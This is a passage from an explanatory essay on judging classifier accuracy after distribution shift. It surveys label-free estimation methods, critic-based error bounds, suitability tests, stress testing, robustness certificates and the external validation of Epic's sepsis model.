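| Camelyon17, tissue images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds pictured on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.96 | 1 |
| CelebA, photographs of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 | 0 |
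| CheXpert, X-rays of one subgroup of ill patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

Artificial corruptions are among the easiest shifts for these methods, and earlier studies relied heavily on them. A method that has done well in many published tests may therefore have been tested little on other kinds of shift. But natural shifts are not always hard. Nine methods are effective on NICO++, which the researchers explain by saying that its shift is mostly a covariate shift.

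No method works on every dataset, and the best choice varies between them. Difference of confidences is the only effective method on Waterbirds, with a correlation of 0.83, but on CheXpert its correlation is −0.75, which means it ranks the models almost in reverse order. Without labels, a user cannot tell which of these situations applies.

The reversal on Waterbirds occurs because COT assumes that the mix of classes has barely changed, but all the test images in this case show waterbirds. Suppose three quarters of the birds in the training data were landbirds. A perfect model labels every test image "waterbird", which is far from the old mix, so a method like COT gives it a low score. A model that wrongly labels three quarters of the images "landbird" matches the old mix exactly and gets the best possible score. *ODP-Bench* acknowledges that it may be unfair to test COT on such data, but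 a user who doesn't know how the class mix has changed could also use COT on such data by mistake.

These correlations measure how well a method ranks models, not how close its estimates are to the true accuracy. If three models have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and a method estimates 99%, 98% and 97%, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the worst model's estimate is 27 points too high. The researchers chose this measure because most of the methods produce a score rather than an accuracy. It suits a user who wants to pick the best of several models, but a manufacturer deciding whether a single classifier is at least 90% accurate needs to know the size of the error, which could be large even for methods this benchmark calls "effective".

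### Spurious correlations and robust training

The three datasets with the lowest average correlations, Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, all involve spurious correlations. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training photographs are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with being female. They then confidently classify blond men as not blond. Confident errors like these cause ATC to fail in the earlier example.

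Each of these three test sets also contains only one class, which might be enough to cause the failures. *ODP-Bench* checked this by testing five methods on PACS, a collection of objects from seven categories in four styles, such as photographs and sketches. Each test used a single category, so every image again had the same label, but there was no strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every category. For the same five methods, it was 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert.

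This is good evidence that a one-class test set does not make these five methods fail and that spurious correlations are an important cause of the failures. It is not a controlled experiment, because PACS differs from the other datasets in many ways. The evidence also doesn't cover COT, which was not among the five.

The researchers then tested whether performance is easier to predict for models trained to be robust. They trained models on PACS with four methods designed to help with shifted data. Averaged over all ten prediction methods, the rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.62 for these models, compared with 0.55 for models with ordinary training. The researchers suggest that robust training narrows the gap between old and new performance, which makes the new performance easier to predict. If so, label-free methods work best on the models for which they are least needed. But the improvement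 is small and comes from a single dataset, and some prediction methods did worse on the robust models.

### A bound from a critic

An estimate of a classifier's error can be too high or too low, whereas an upper bound is meant never to be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive such a bound from a critic.

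Let *h* be the classifier and *g* any other way of labelling the inputs. The disagreement discrepancy between them is

Δ(*h*, *g*) = (how often they disagree on new data) − (how often they disagree on old data)

If *g* is the true labelling, then every disagreement is an error by the classifier. The discrepancy is then the rise in the error rate, so

error on new data = error on old data + Δ(*h*, true labels)

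This equation always holds, but nobody can calculate the last term without new labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic to agree with the classifier on old data and to disagree with it on new data, which makes the discrepancy as large as they can get it. They then assume that the true labels do not produce a larger discrepancy than the critic. This gives

error on new data ≤ error on old data + Δ(*h*, critic)

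Suppose the classifier has an error of 5% on held-out old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old data and 30% of the new data. The bound is then 5% + 30% − 2% = 33%.

Those percentages come from samples, so the full bound has another term to allow for chance:

√[(*n*ₛ + 4*n*ₜ) ln(1/δ) / (2*n*ₛ*n*ₜ)]

Here *n*ₛ and *n*ₜ are the numbers of old and new inputs, and δ is the accepted probability that chance makes the bound too low. With 10,000 of each and δ = 1%, the term is about 3.4 points, so the bound is about 36%. With 68 new images, the size of the paper's smallest test sets, the term would be almost 19 points.

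The critic learns only a new weighting of the network's existing features or class scores. A more flexible critic could disagree with the classifier on nearly all the new data, which would make the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that a simple critic is enough because the true labels are not chosen to maximize the classifier's error. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the old labels implies a low error on the new data, they consider it more likely that the error is low than that the true labels follow a very complicated rule.

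Older bounds for learning under distribution shift consider every pair of classifiers in a set, which usually makes them too loose to be useful. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound considers only the classifier that an engineer wants to use. It relies on an assumption about the critic instead of the unknown λ in the older bounds. Rosenfeld and Garg state that, apart from the effects of chance, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The assumption is still useful because people can reason about when it might fail.

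Concept shift is one such case. A critic that must agree with a German classifier on German speed-limit signs cannot disagree with it on British signs that look the same but mean a different speed. The discrepancy would therefore be close to zero, and the bound on error would be far too low.

### How well the bound did

Rosenfeld and Garg compared their bound with earlier estimates on 11 image datasets. The table shows how far each method was from the true accuracy on average, and how often the true error was no higher than the method's figure.

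| Method | Average distance from true accuracy, in points | Cases in which the true error was no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic on class scores, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% |

ATC's estimates were closest to the true accuracy, but they were too high in 70% of cases, by 8.4 points on average. The earlier methods also overestimated accuracy more when the true error was higher. This pattern is unsafe because users rely on the estimate most when a classifier has begun to fail. The bound remained valid even where accuracy had dropped by up to 70 points.

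These figures exclude networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, for which the researchers expected problems. Such training uses unlabelled new data to make a network's features look the same for old and new inputs. To disagree only on the new data, a critic needs features that differ between old and new inputs. If a critic disagrees on 2% of the old data and 30% of the new, for example, an engineer could label every disputed picture as new and the rest as old, and would be right about 64% of the time given equal numbers of each. Training that removes this difference also limits the critic, without necessarily reducing the classifier's errors. For these networks, the bound based on class scores held in only 75% of cases, compared with 18% for ATC.

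### Later work on the critic

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the bound for new data that partly resemble the old. The critic has to agree with the classifier on old pictures and disagree on new ones, which is hard when the pictures look alike. Mishra and Liu train another classifier to distinguish old from new data, and give less weight to the critic's disagreement on pictures that could be either.

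Mishra and Liu's bound also assumes that the classifier makes no more errors on the new data than on the old in the region where the two overlap. That seems reasonable for a covariate shift, but it would be false for a British speed limit sign. For networks without domain-adversarial training, and with a critic on class scores, their bound was on average 11.9 points from the true accuracy, compared with 15.3 for the original. It held in 93% of cases, compared with 99% for the original. Chance should have made either bound fail at most 1% of the time, so the new one failed too often. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap.

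Standard methods for training networks need a loss function that changes smoothly, but a count of disagreements changes in jumps, so researchers train the critic with a smooth substitute. In December 2025, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the earlier substitutes can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data.

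The error affects inputs that are only somewhat more common in the new data than in the old. To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the classifier on these inputs, because this adds more to the discrepancy on the new data than it subtracts on the old. But with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss function and the 43 classes of the German sign benchmark, the best-scoring critic would agree with the classifier unless the input was about twice as common in the new data. This makes both the discrepancy and the bound on the classifier's error too small.

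Marchant and colleagues propose a loss function that penalises only the probability the critic gives to the classifier's answer, and prove that it avoids this problem. The new loss gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. When they altered half of the new images to make the bound fail, it failed every time. They also used critics to detect harmful shifts in heart disease data. With samples of only ten patients, the new loss raised the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, from 0.82 to 0.91.

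Even so, when the researchers set a very low permitted failure rate, the bounds exceeded it with either loss function, whereas Rosenfeld and Garg found that failures stayed within the permitted rate. The difference may be partly because the later study included some models with domain-adversarial training. A better loss function improves the search for a critic, but it cannot guarantee that the true labels are less extreme than the critic.

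### Testing for a drop in accuracy

A user may need only some assurance that accuracy has not fallen too far, rather than an exact figure. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this.

To build a suitability filter, engineers first take labelled old data that the classifier did not see in training and record 12 signals for each input, such as the classifier's confidence and the gap between its two highest scores. A simple model learns from these signals to predict the probability that the classifier is right. Engineers then average this probability over the old test data and over the new unlabelled data. The filter outputs "suitable" only if the averages give strong evidence that accuracy has not dropped by more than a chosen margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Too little data therefore leads to "inconclusive", whereas an ordinary test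 for a change in the data would raise no alarm.

The probability that an unsuitable classifier passes is guaranteed to be at most, say, 5% only if the predicted probabilities of being right are accurate on the new data too, or if the engineers know how far off they are. Pouget and colleagues state that the rate of false approvals otherwise has no guaranteed limit. They recommend occasionally collecting a small labelled sample from the new setting and using it to adjust the margin.

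For example, suppose the margin is 5 points and the classifier's accuracy on old data is 90%, which the filter estimates correctly. On the new data the filter estimates 88%, a drop of 2 points, so with enough data the classifier would pass. A labelled sample shows that its true accuracy there is 80%, so the filter's estimate is 8 points too high. The adjusted margin is 5 − 8 = −3, so the classifier could pass only if the estimate on new data were at least 93%. This adjustment works for later batches only if the filter overestimates accuracy by the same amount.

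The experiments used no such adjustment and a margin of zero, and the filter still did well. On satellite images it made almost 29,000 decisions. It never output "suitable" in the roughly 8,400 cases where accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points, but it sometimes did when the drop was smaller. The number of decisions makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the decisions come from combining 46 sets of user images with three versions of one classifier and many divisions of the old data. One could reasonably conclude that the filter works on these satellite images, but not that it would work on 29,000 different shifts.

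Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift and average accuracy. They write that it does not address safety-critical uses in which each output matters. A sign classifier could pass with an average accuracy of 97% even if it misclassified nearly every picture of one rare sign.

### Outside models and radar

The methods so far rely mostly on the classifier itself or on networks trained on the same data, which may make the same errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds predictions from a separately trained model, either CLIP or the similar SigLIP.

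FRAP first adjusts the outside model's confidence to a scale similar to the classifier's. It then mixes the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about a picture, and measures how well the classifier's output matches the mixture. Finally, it converts these measurements into an estimated error rate, using a threshold chosen as in ATC.

Across 18 groups of shifted data, FRAP with CLIP was off by 6.5 points on average. The next best method, a variant of COT, was off by 6.7, and ATC by about 8.5. The errors varied widely between groups. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, FRAP was off by 2.1 points and ATC by at least 12. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points, while plain average confidence was off by 2.0.

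Li and colleagues also replaced the outside model's outputs with random numbers, and the average error rose to 8.1 points. Most of the improvement over ATC therefore comes from the information in CLIP's outputs, but the improvement is modest. They note that FRAP depends on the information the outside model provides, and that how to choose the best model remains an open question. CLIP and SigLIP are small by the standards of 2026, so a stronger model might do better. FRAP should help most where the outside model stays accurate after the shift and the classifier doesn't, as with CLIP and ResNet50 on Polish road signs. If both models misclassify the same signs in the same way, their agreement would make the estimate worse.

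Labels are particularly hard to get for radar. A radar detector classifies each echo as a target, such as a ship, or as clutter (unwanted reflections from the surroundings). Clutter changes with the conditions, and an operator often cannot check at the time whether a target was present. Zang and colleagues estimate a detector's error from the distance between the class probabilities it outputs in use and the mix of labels in its training data. On a public set of radar measurements, their estimates were consistently more accurate than those of other label-free methods.

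Their method would detect a fault that makes a radar report far too many targets, even if the detector is confident about all of them. But like COT, it uses the old mix of labels as its reference. Suppose 10% of the training echoes came from targets, and the radar is now in a busy shipping lane where 30% do. A perfect detector would report targets in 30% of echoes, and the method would put its error at about 20%, which is a mistake on the cautious side. But a detector that misses two thirds of the targets would report them in 10% of echoes, as in the training data, so the method would put its error close to zero.

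### What a user gets without a stress test

Suppose a manufacturer requires 90% accuracy and has never tested its classifier on shifted data. Its cars start to send unlabelled pictures from a new country, and ATC estimates that the classifier is 93% accurate on them. This is weak grounds for approval, because ATC usually overestimated accuracy in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, often by more than the 3-point margin here. An estimate of 75% would be more useful. ATC can also underestimate accuracy, but such a low estimate would be a good reason to stop relying on the classifier until someone has labelled some of the pictures.

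The manufacturer could subtract a safety margin from the estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this with the earlier methods, choosing the margin using all but one dataset and applying it to the one left out. The adjusted estimates came fairly close to the desired reliability but didn't reach it, and they were further from the true accuracy than the critic's bound was.

The bound is safer, but relying on it would mean rejecting many good classifiers. With a critic on class scores, it was about 15 points above the true error on average, so a classifier with a true error of 5% might get a bound of 20% and fail the manufacturer's requirement. A bound of 8% would be real evidence in the classifier's favour, as long as the manufacturer had reason to think the meaning of the signs had not changed.

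A small labelled sample can be as informative as any of these figures. If a classifier is right on 150 of 200 randomly chosen new pictures, its accuracy on the new pictures is between about 69% and 81% with 95% confidence, however the data have shifted. Label-free estimates can help the manufacturer decide where to spend its labelling budget. It could start with the country where the estimate is lowest.

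With labelled data from a stress test, the engineers could also have checked whether ATC's estimate in fog was close to the classifier's true accuracy there, and whether the classifier was confident when it made errors. Without that test, they don't know whether the 93% estimate for the new country resembles the estimates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images or those on CelebA.

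## What does robustness validated before deployment add?

A stress test counts a classifier's right and wrong answers on data that differ from the training data, which no label-free method can do. Engineers run it before deployment, so they can still retrain the classifier, limit its use or reject it. The count covers only the changes in the test, so its value depends largely on how well the engineers chose those changes.

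### Leaving out a hospital, a camera or a country

Engineers can stress-test a classifier without collecting new data by leaving one hospital, camera or country at a time out of training and testing on the one left out, as Zhao and colleagues did with countries. An ordinary test splits the data at random, so records from every hospital end up in both the training set and the test set.

Testing on random splits of the data and testing on left-out studies can give very different results. *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* describes models that diagnose infections from gene activity, using data from many studies. Random splits made the models look much better than they were, probably because samples from the same study appeared on both sides. Some of the top-ranked models did worse than random guessing on held-out data. When the researchers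 left out whole studies instead, they found models that generalized better.

*Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports a similar test, at seven hospitals in Sichuan, China, of models that identified which pathogens had caused a respiratory infection. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.107 at the hospital left out, 31% lower than in the ordinary test. It ranged from 0.049 to 0.140 across the hospitals. The researchers call this "quasi-external" validation because the seven hospitals shared a surveillance protocol and laboratory procedures. A hospital in another country might differ much more.

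A test like this supports a claim about one more hospital of the same sort. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to such tests, advises engineers to decide first what will be new when the classifier is used, such as a patient, a device or a hospital, and to split the data accordingly. It also warns that the estimates are very uncertain when there are few hospitals. The Sichuan study had more than 21,000 samples but only seven observations of the effect of changing hospitals. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) notes that many datasets cover only three or four settings, which can hardly represent all the settings in which a classifier might be used.

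### Making the change on purpose

Engineers can also alter labelled pictures themselves, for example by adding artificial fog at five strengths to pictures of road signs. The labels stay the same, so the engineers can count the errors at each strength. Suppose a classifier is 97% accurate at strength 2, 93% at strength 3 and 81% at strength 4. If the requirement is 90% accuracy, the engineers have validated the classifier for this artificial fog up to strength 3.

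But artificial fog may be a poor substitute for real fog. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that assign each pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or pedestrian. It compared the models' scores on 15 artificial corruptions of medium strength with their scores on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The correlation between the average scores was 0.76. Scores on artificial snow predicted scores on real snow well, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation was only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

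A safety decision should still draw on real photographs of such conditions, although Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to take them. A high correlation means that models which do better on artificial corruptions also tend to do better on real ones, but a model that scores 93% in artificial fog may still score 80% in real fog. It would be better to use artificial corruptions to look for weaknesses, then check the classifier on a smaller set of real, labelled photographs.

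Some shifts change only how often each kind of picture occurs. Engineers can prepare for these by measuring accuracy separately in each subgroup. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the subgroup accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If a classifier is right on 94% of daytime pictures and 62% of night pictures, it will be right on at least 62% overall, even if every picture is taken at night. This holds only if accuracy within each subgroup stays the same and the engineers have not overlooked a subgroup. They also need enough pictures of each subgroup to measure its accuracy precisely. If a classifier is right on 27 of 30 snow-covered signs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such signs is about 74% to 97%.

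Several properties can also change at once. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, using datasets that label every picture for several properties. In the simplest dataset, the classifier names a shape while the shape's colour, its size and the background colour vary. By choosing the training pictures, the researchers could pair a colour with a particular shape only in training, make the colour rare in training, or leave it out of training. They evaluated 26 methods and more than 100,000 models.

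Combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones, so a classifier that passes one test in fog and another at night may still fail on a foggy night. Spurious correlations were an exception, because they lowered accuracy the most by themselves and adding another shift made almost no difference.

The engineers also have to decide what counts as passing. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict movements, has separate scores for how well a model performs under a shift and how well it maintains its performance. A sign classifier whose accuracy drops from 60% to 59% is very stable, but a driver would be better off with one whose accuracy drops from 97% to 91%.

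### When the population and the data quality both change

Sometimes the world changes and the records become faulty at the same time. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If the recorded listening time falls, people may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. A failed link between two databases may also have filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases, but the effects on the model differ.

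Existing methods usually assume one of these causes. Reweighting the old labelled records gave an estimate of the model's F1 score that was off by 0.01 when people really listened less and by 0.16 when the link had failed. Optimal transport, which pairs new records with old ones and carries over the old labels, was off by 0.41 when people listened less and by 0.05 when the link had failed. When both happened, reweighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while assuming that the score had not changed was off by only 0.06.

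The paper's own method reproduces both changes on old labelled records. If age is missing from 60% of the new records, for example, engineers remove ages from the old records until the same share is missing, then fill the gaps as the live system does. Next, they give more weight to old records that resemble the new ones in properties the fault did not affect, such as country. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compare its outputs with the known labels.

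The researchers inserted faults into real datasets and tested this on them. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy when the fault was missing values.

| Method | Twelve benchmark datasets | Subscription cancellations | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy has not changed | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Reweight the old records only | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
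| Reproduce the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce both changes | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes gave the best estimates of accuracy in all three columns, though not of every other measure. The experiments favoured the method because the researchers knew which faults they had inserted. When they inserted four faults and pretended to know about only some, the estimates were worse, but improved with each fault they took into account.

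The method also requires that the old labels still apply to people with the same unaffected properties. In a twelve-week example, the model's performance dropped sharply in week eight, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The method missed this drop, which was not caused by the inserted faults.

This is in effect a stress test that engineers run after deployment, once they know what has changed. They can also run it in advance for faults they can foresee. For a car that may cross a border with a dirty lens, they could add simulated dirt to labelled pictures and give more weight to the kinds of road common in the neighbouring country. If that country's signs use different drawings, they would need labelled pictures of those too.

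### Certificates for shifts of bounded size

A stress test covers particular examples of a shift, and a worse example of the same size may exist. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) warns against concluding that a model is robust because a search found no harmful example. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that accuracy will stay above a certain level for every shift up to a stated size.

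The simplest certificate uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For a fixed classifier, "the output is wrong" is an event, because each combination of a picture and its label makes the output either right or wrong. If we measure the distance between the old and new distributions of pictures and labels together, the probability of this event can therefore change by at most that distance:

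error in use ≤ error in the training phase + total variation distance

If a classifier was 95% accurate and the distance is at most 0.1, its accuracy can't fall below 85%. It would fall to exactly 85% if the shift replaced correctly classified cases, making up a tenth of the total, with cases the classifier gets wrong.

This certificate works for any classifier and any kind of shift, but nobody can check the distance without labels. Unlabelled data give only the distance between the inputs, which may be much smaller. For the ring detector, the share of pictures with a ring rose from 65% to 80%, so the distance between the inputs is 0.15, whatever the labels are.

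| What happened to the labels | Distance between inputs | Distance between inputs and labels together | Highest error the certificate allows | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.15 | 0.15 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Label shift | 0.15 | 0.30 | 55% | 16% |
| Every output is now wrong | 0.15 | 0.75 | 100% | 100% |

Under covariate shift the two distances are equal, so engineers with good reason to assume it could use the certificate without new labels. But this rarely helps with photographs. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that total variation reaches its maximum of 1 when the old and new data do not overlap, as with the German and Austrian drawings. The certificate is then compatible with any accuracy.

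Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use another measure, the Hellinger distance, which also runs from 0 to 1. If the old error is *e* and the distance is at most ρ, then

error in use ≤ *e* + 2*C*√(*e*(1 − *e*)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2*e*), where *C* = ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²)

This bound holds when ρ² is at most 1 − √*e*. If the error on the old data is 5% and the distance is 0.1, the error after deployment is at most 12.9%. The formula needs only the classifier's error rate, so it applies to networks of any size.

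Weber and colleagues tested the formula on a classifier that had to separate the digits 0 to 4, all green in training, from the digits 5 to 9, all red. They then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a tenth of the digits have swapped colours, the formula gives a maximum error of 10% for a classifier that was perfect before, and one that relied entirely on colour would reach that maximum. A spurious correlation can therefore produce the worst case. Most shifts are milder, and when the researchers changed the mix of classes at random 100,000 times, the actual errors stayed clearly below the certified limits. They add that the Hellinger distance is generally difficult to estimate from data, even under covariate shift.

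Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem of overlap by measuring how much each picture has to change. To protect a classifier against changes in colour, for example, they randomly alter the colours of every picture before classifying it. The classifier then receives nearly the same range of inputs from the original picture as from a slightly recoloured one, so its accuracy cannot differ much between them. If the random alterations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the data have changed by *d* on average, accuracy changes by at most erf(*d*/(2√2σ)), where erf is a standard function related to the area under a bell curve. If *d* is a quarter of σ, this limit is about 10 percentage points. The certificate covers only the chosen type of change, and it assumes that every picture keeps its label.

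Gokavarapu and colleagues propose a more general bound, in which the average loss (a measure of how bad the errors are) rises by at most the size of the shift multiplied by the model's sensitivity to its input. They assume covariate shift, but this is not enough, because their proof compares the losses on two different inputs as if both had the same label probabilities. For example, a classifier that always answers "speed limit" has zero sensitivity, so the bound implies that its loss cannot rise. But if the share of signs with a ring fell from 65% to 35% under covariate shift, speed limits would become rarer, and the classifier's error rate would rise from 50% to about 66%. The bound needs a further assumption, such as that label probabilities change only slowly as the input changes.

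Certificates also stop working when the shift is larger than engineers allowed for. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests methods that output a set of labels meant to contain the right one in a stated share of cases. On artificially corrupted photographs, the standard method, which does not allow for shift, fell short of that share at every severity. One of the methods adjusted for shift reached it at low severity, but all the methods got worse as the corruptions became stronger.

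### Reading a distance with and without validation

A stress test changes what engineers may conclude from a monitor that measures the distance between recent inputs and the training data.

| | Robustness to this kind of shift validated | Robustness to this kind of shift not validated |
|---|---|---|
| Small distance | Accuracy is probably close to the measured figures, unless the relation between inputs and labels has changed | The ordinary test score is relevant evidence, unless that relation has changed or the monitor has missed an important difference |
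| Large distance | Accuracy probably meets the requirement, if the change is of the tested kind and no larger than in the test | Nothing follows about accuracy, which may be high or low |

According to *SafeML*, people can trust a classifier's accuracy if the distance is very low. This is reasonable only if they can rule out a concept shift, such as the change to miles per hour when a car enters Britain. Comparing inputs cannot detect such a shift, and testing the classifier in fog beforehand would not help either. The manufacturer needs labels or outside information, such as a map that shows which country the car is in. A monitor that compares one feature at a time can also miss important differences, as with the XOR data.

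Validation makes the most difference when the distance is large, because a good result in fog of the same density can justify keeping a classifier that engineers would otherwise stop using. Without such a result, they should collect labels or switch to a fallback, even though the classifier may be working perfectly.

### The argument for the principle

The case for validating robustness before deployment rests on five claims:

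1. Nobody has the right answers at the moment of use, so people have to infer a classifier's accuracy from other evidence.
2. Unlabelled inputs and the classifier's outputs do not determine its accuracy without an assumption about how labels relate to the new inputs.
3. A good ordinary test score does not justify such an assumption.
4. Labelled data from the changed conditions can justify it.
5. In use, errors may do harm before anyone can collect those labels.

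It follows that people who intend to rely on a classifier under changed conditions should test it under those conditions first.

Garg and colleagues proved the claim about unlabelled data, so it is the most secure part of the argument. The claim about test scores relies on experiments, such as those with networks that differed only in their random seed. This claim is compatible with the line Miller and colleagues found, because engineers who have the labelled data to fit that line have already stress-tested other models.

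The claim about harm depends on the application. A self-driving car may crash within seconds of misreading a sign, but a streaming service that recommends the wrong film can wait for feedback and correct the model. For the streaming service, a labelled test soon after deployment may be enough.

The argument also has a gap, because a stress test requires an assumption too. Engineers who have tested a classifier in fog must assume that labels relate to the new inputs as they did in the test. Garg and colleagues' result applies here too, so unlabelled pictures cannot confirm this. But the assumption is narrower than the one a label-free estimate needs, and people can often support it with other evidence. A weather report can confirm that there is fog, and a map can confirm that the car is still in Germany. It is much harder to find outside evidence that the classifier's confidence is still as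 reliable as it was.

### Objections

An untested classifier may still be accurate. Rabanser and colleagues' classifier, for instance, performed well on the unseen sides of objects. This is consistent with the principle, which concerns what people have reason to believe. But a manufacturer that follows the principle by waiting for a stress test will sometimes hold back a classifier that would have worked, and if drivers have no sign recognition in the meantime, the delay may cause accidents too. The principle therefore leaves open whether to deploy an untested classifier, but nobody should count on high accuracy when deciding.

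A more serious objection is that no one can test every shift. Signs can fade, lean, lose their reflective coating or disappear behind a new kind of advertisement, in any combination. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) studies certificates for classifiers that may decline to classify some inputs. It considers all covariate shifts that make no input more than a fixed number of times as common as before, and proves that no method can reliably certify a classifier against all of them at once, however much data the method has. Its practical certificate therefore covers only a finite list of shifts that engineers write down in advance.

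Because of this objection, the principle must say what a classifier should be robust to. Validation must cover specific shifts up to specific sizes, such as "fog with visibility down to 100 metres" or "up to half of all pictures taken at night". The classifier remains untested on anything else. Safety engineers call the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain, and a list of validated shifts can help define it.

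The evidence is mixed on whether a classifier that is robust to one shift will be robust to another. Jeon and colleagues found that methods which improve accuracy under one shift tend to improve it under others, but they cite an earlier finding by Taori and colleagues that robustness to artificial shifts does not guarantee robustness to natural ones. Among D'Amour and colleagues' networks, accuracy on one kind of corruption did not predict accuracy on another. These findings are compatible, because a method can help on average while the models it produces still have different weaknesses. Engineers can use a result from one shift to choose a promising training method, but they still need to test the finished classifier on each shift that matters. Training for robustness does not replace these tests, since in *ODP-Bench* it made accuracy on shifted data only slightly easier to predict.

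With these changes, the principle would be that people should rely on a classifier's accuracy after its data change only if someone has measured it with labels under that kind of change, up to at least the present size, and there is independent reason to think that kind of change has occurred. Where errors are likely to do harm before labels arrive, someone must measure the accuracy before deployment.

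Even a well-chosen stress test loses its value if engineers use it too often. Suppose the requirement is 88% accuracy on 400 foggy pictures, and the classifier's true accuracy in such fog is 85%. The classifier has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the engineers try 20 versions that are no better, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 60%. In practice the versions would make many of the same errors, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. Versions may also score higher only because they have adapted to the way the test produces its fog. Kumar and colleagues warn that training methods designed for one way of altering inputs may fail under another.

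To protect the test, engineers can therefore tune the classifier on some kinds of fog and keep others, along with a set of real photographs, for a single final evaluation. *Model validation in machine learning* describes nested validation, which reduces this kind of optimism by separating the data for choosing a model from the data for judging it. Nested validation takes much more computation and gives more variable estimates.

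Engineers can also correct for the number of attempts. *ShiftGuard* (2026) certifies image classifiers that decline to answer when a picture looks unreliable. The researchers compared 315 rules for when to decline, and set their limits so that all 315 guarantees would hold together with 95% confidence. These limits were very cautious, so the classifiers declined more pictures than necessary. They were wrong on only about 2% of the pictures they accepted, although the permitted error rate was 5%. The certificate covers only clean pictures from the same source as the calibration data, so a manufacturer would still need a separate labelled test for fog.

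## What has happened to classifiers in use?

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence about classifiers in use, because patients' records eventually show who was ill. Researchers can then compare a model's outputs with the right answers, but those answers become available months or years after doctors needed them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each hospital patient a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which released the model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

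According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had tested its sepsis prediction model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It reported an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

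Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUROC of 0.63. They also counted alerts at a threshold of 6, and their figures imply these totals:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

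The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its accuracy was about 80%, but a program that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time. A requirement should therefore set separate limits on missed cases and false alarms when one class is rare.

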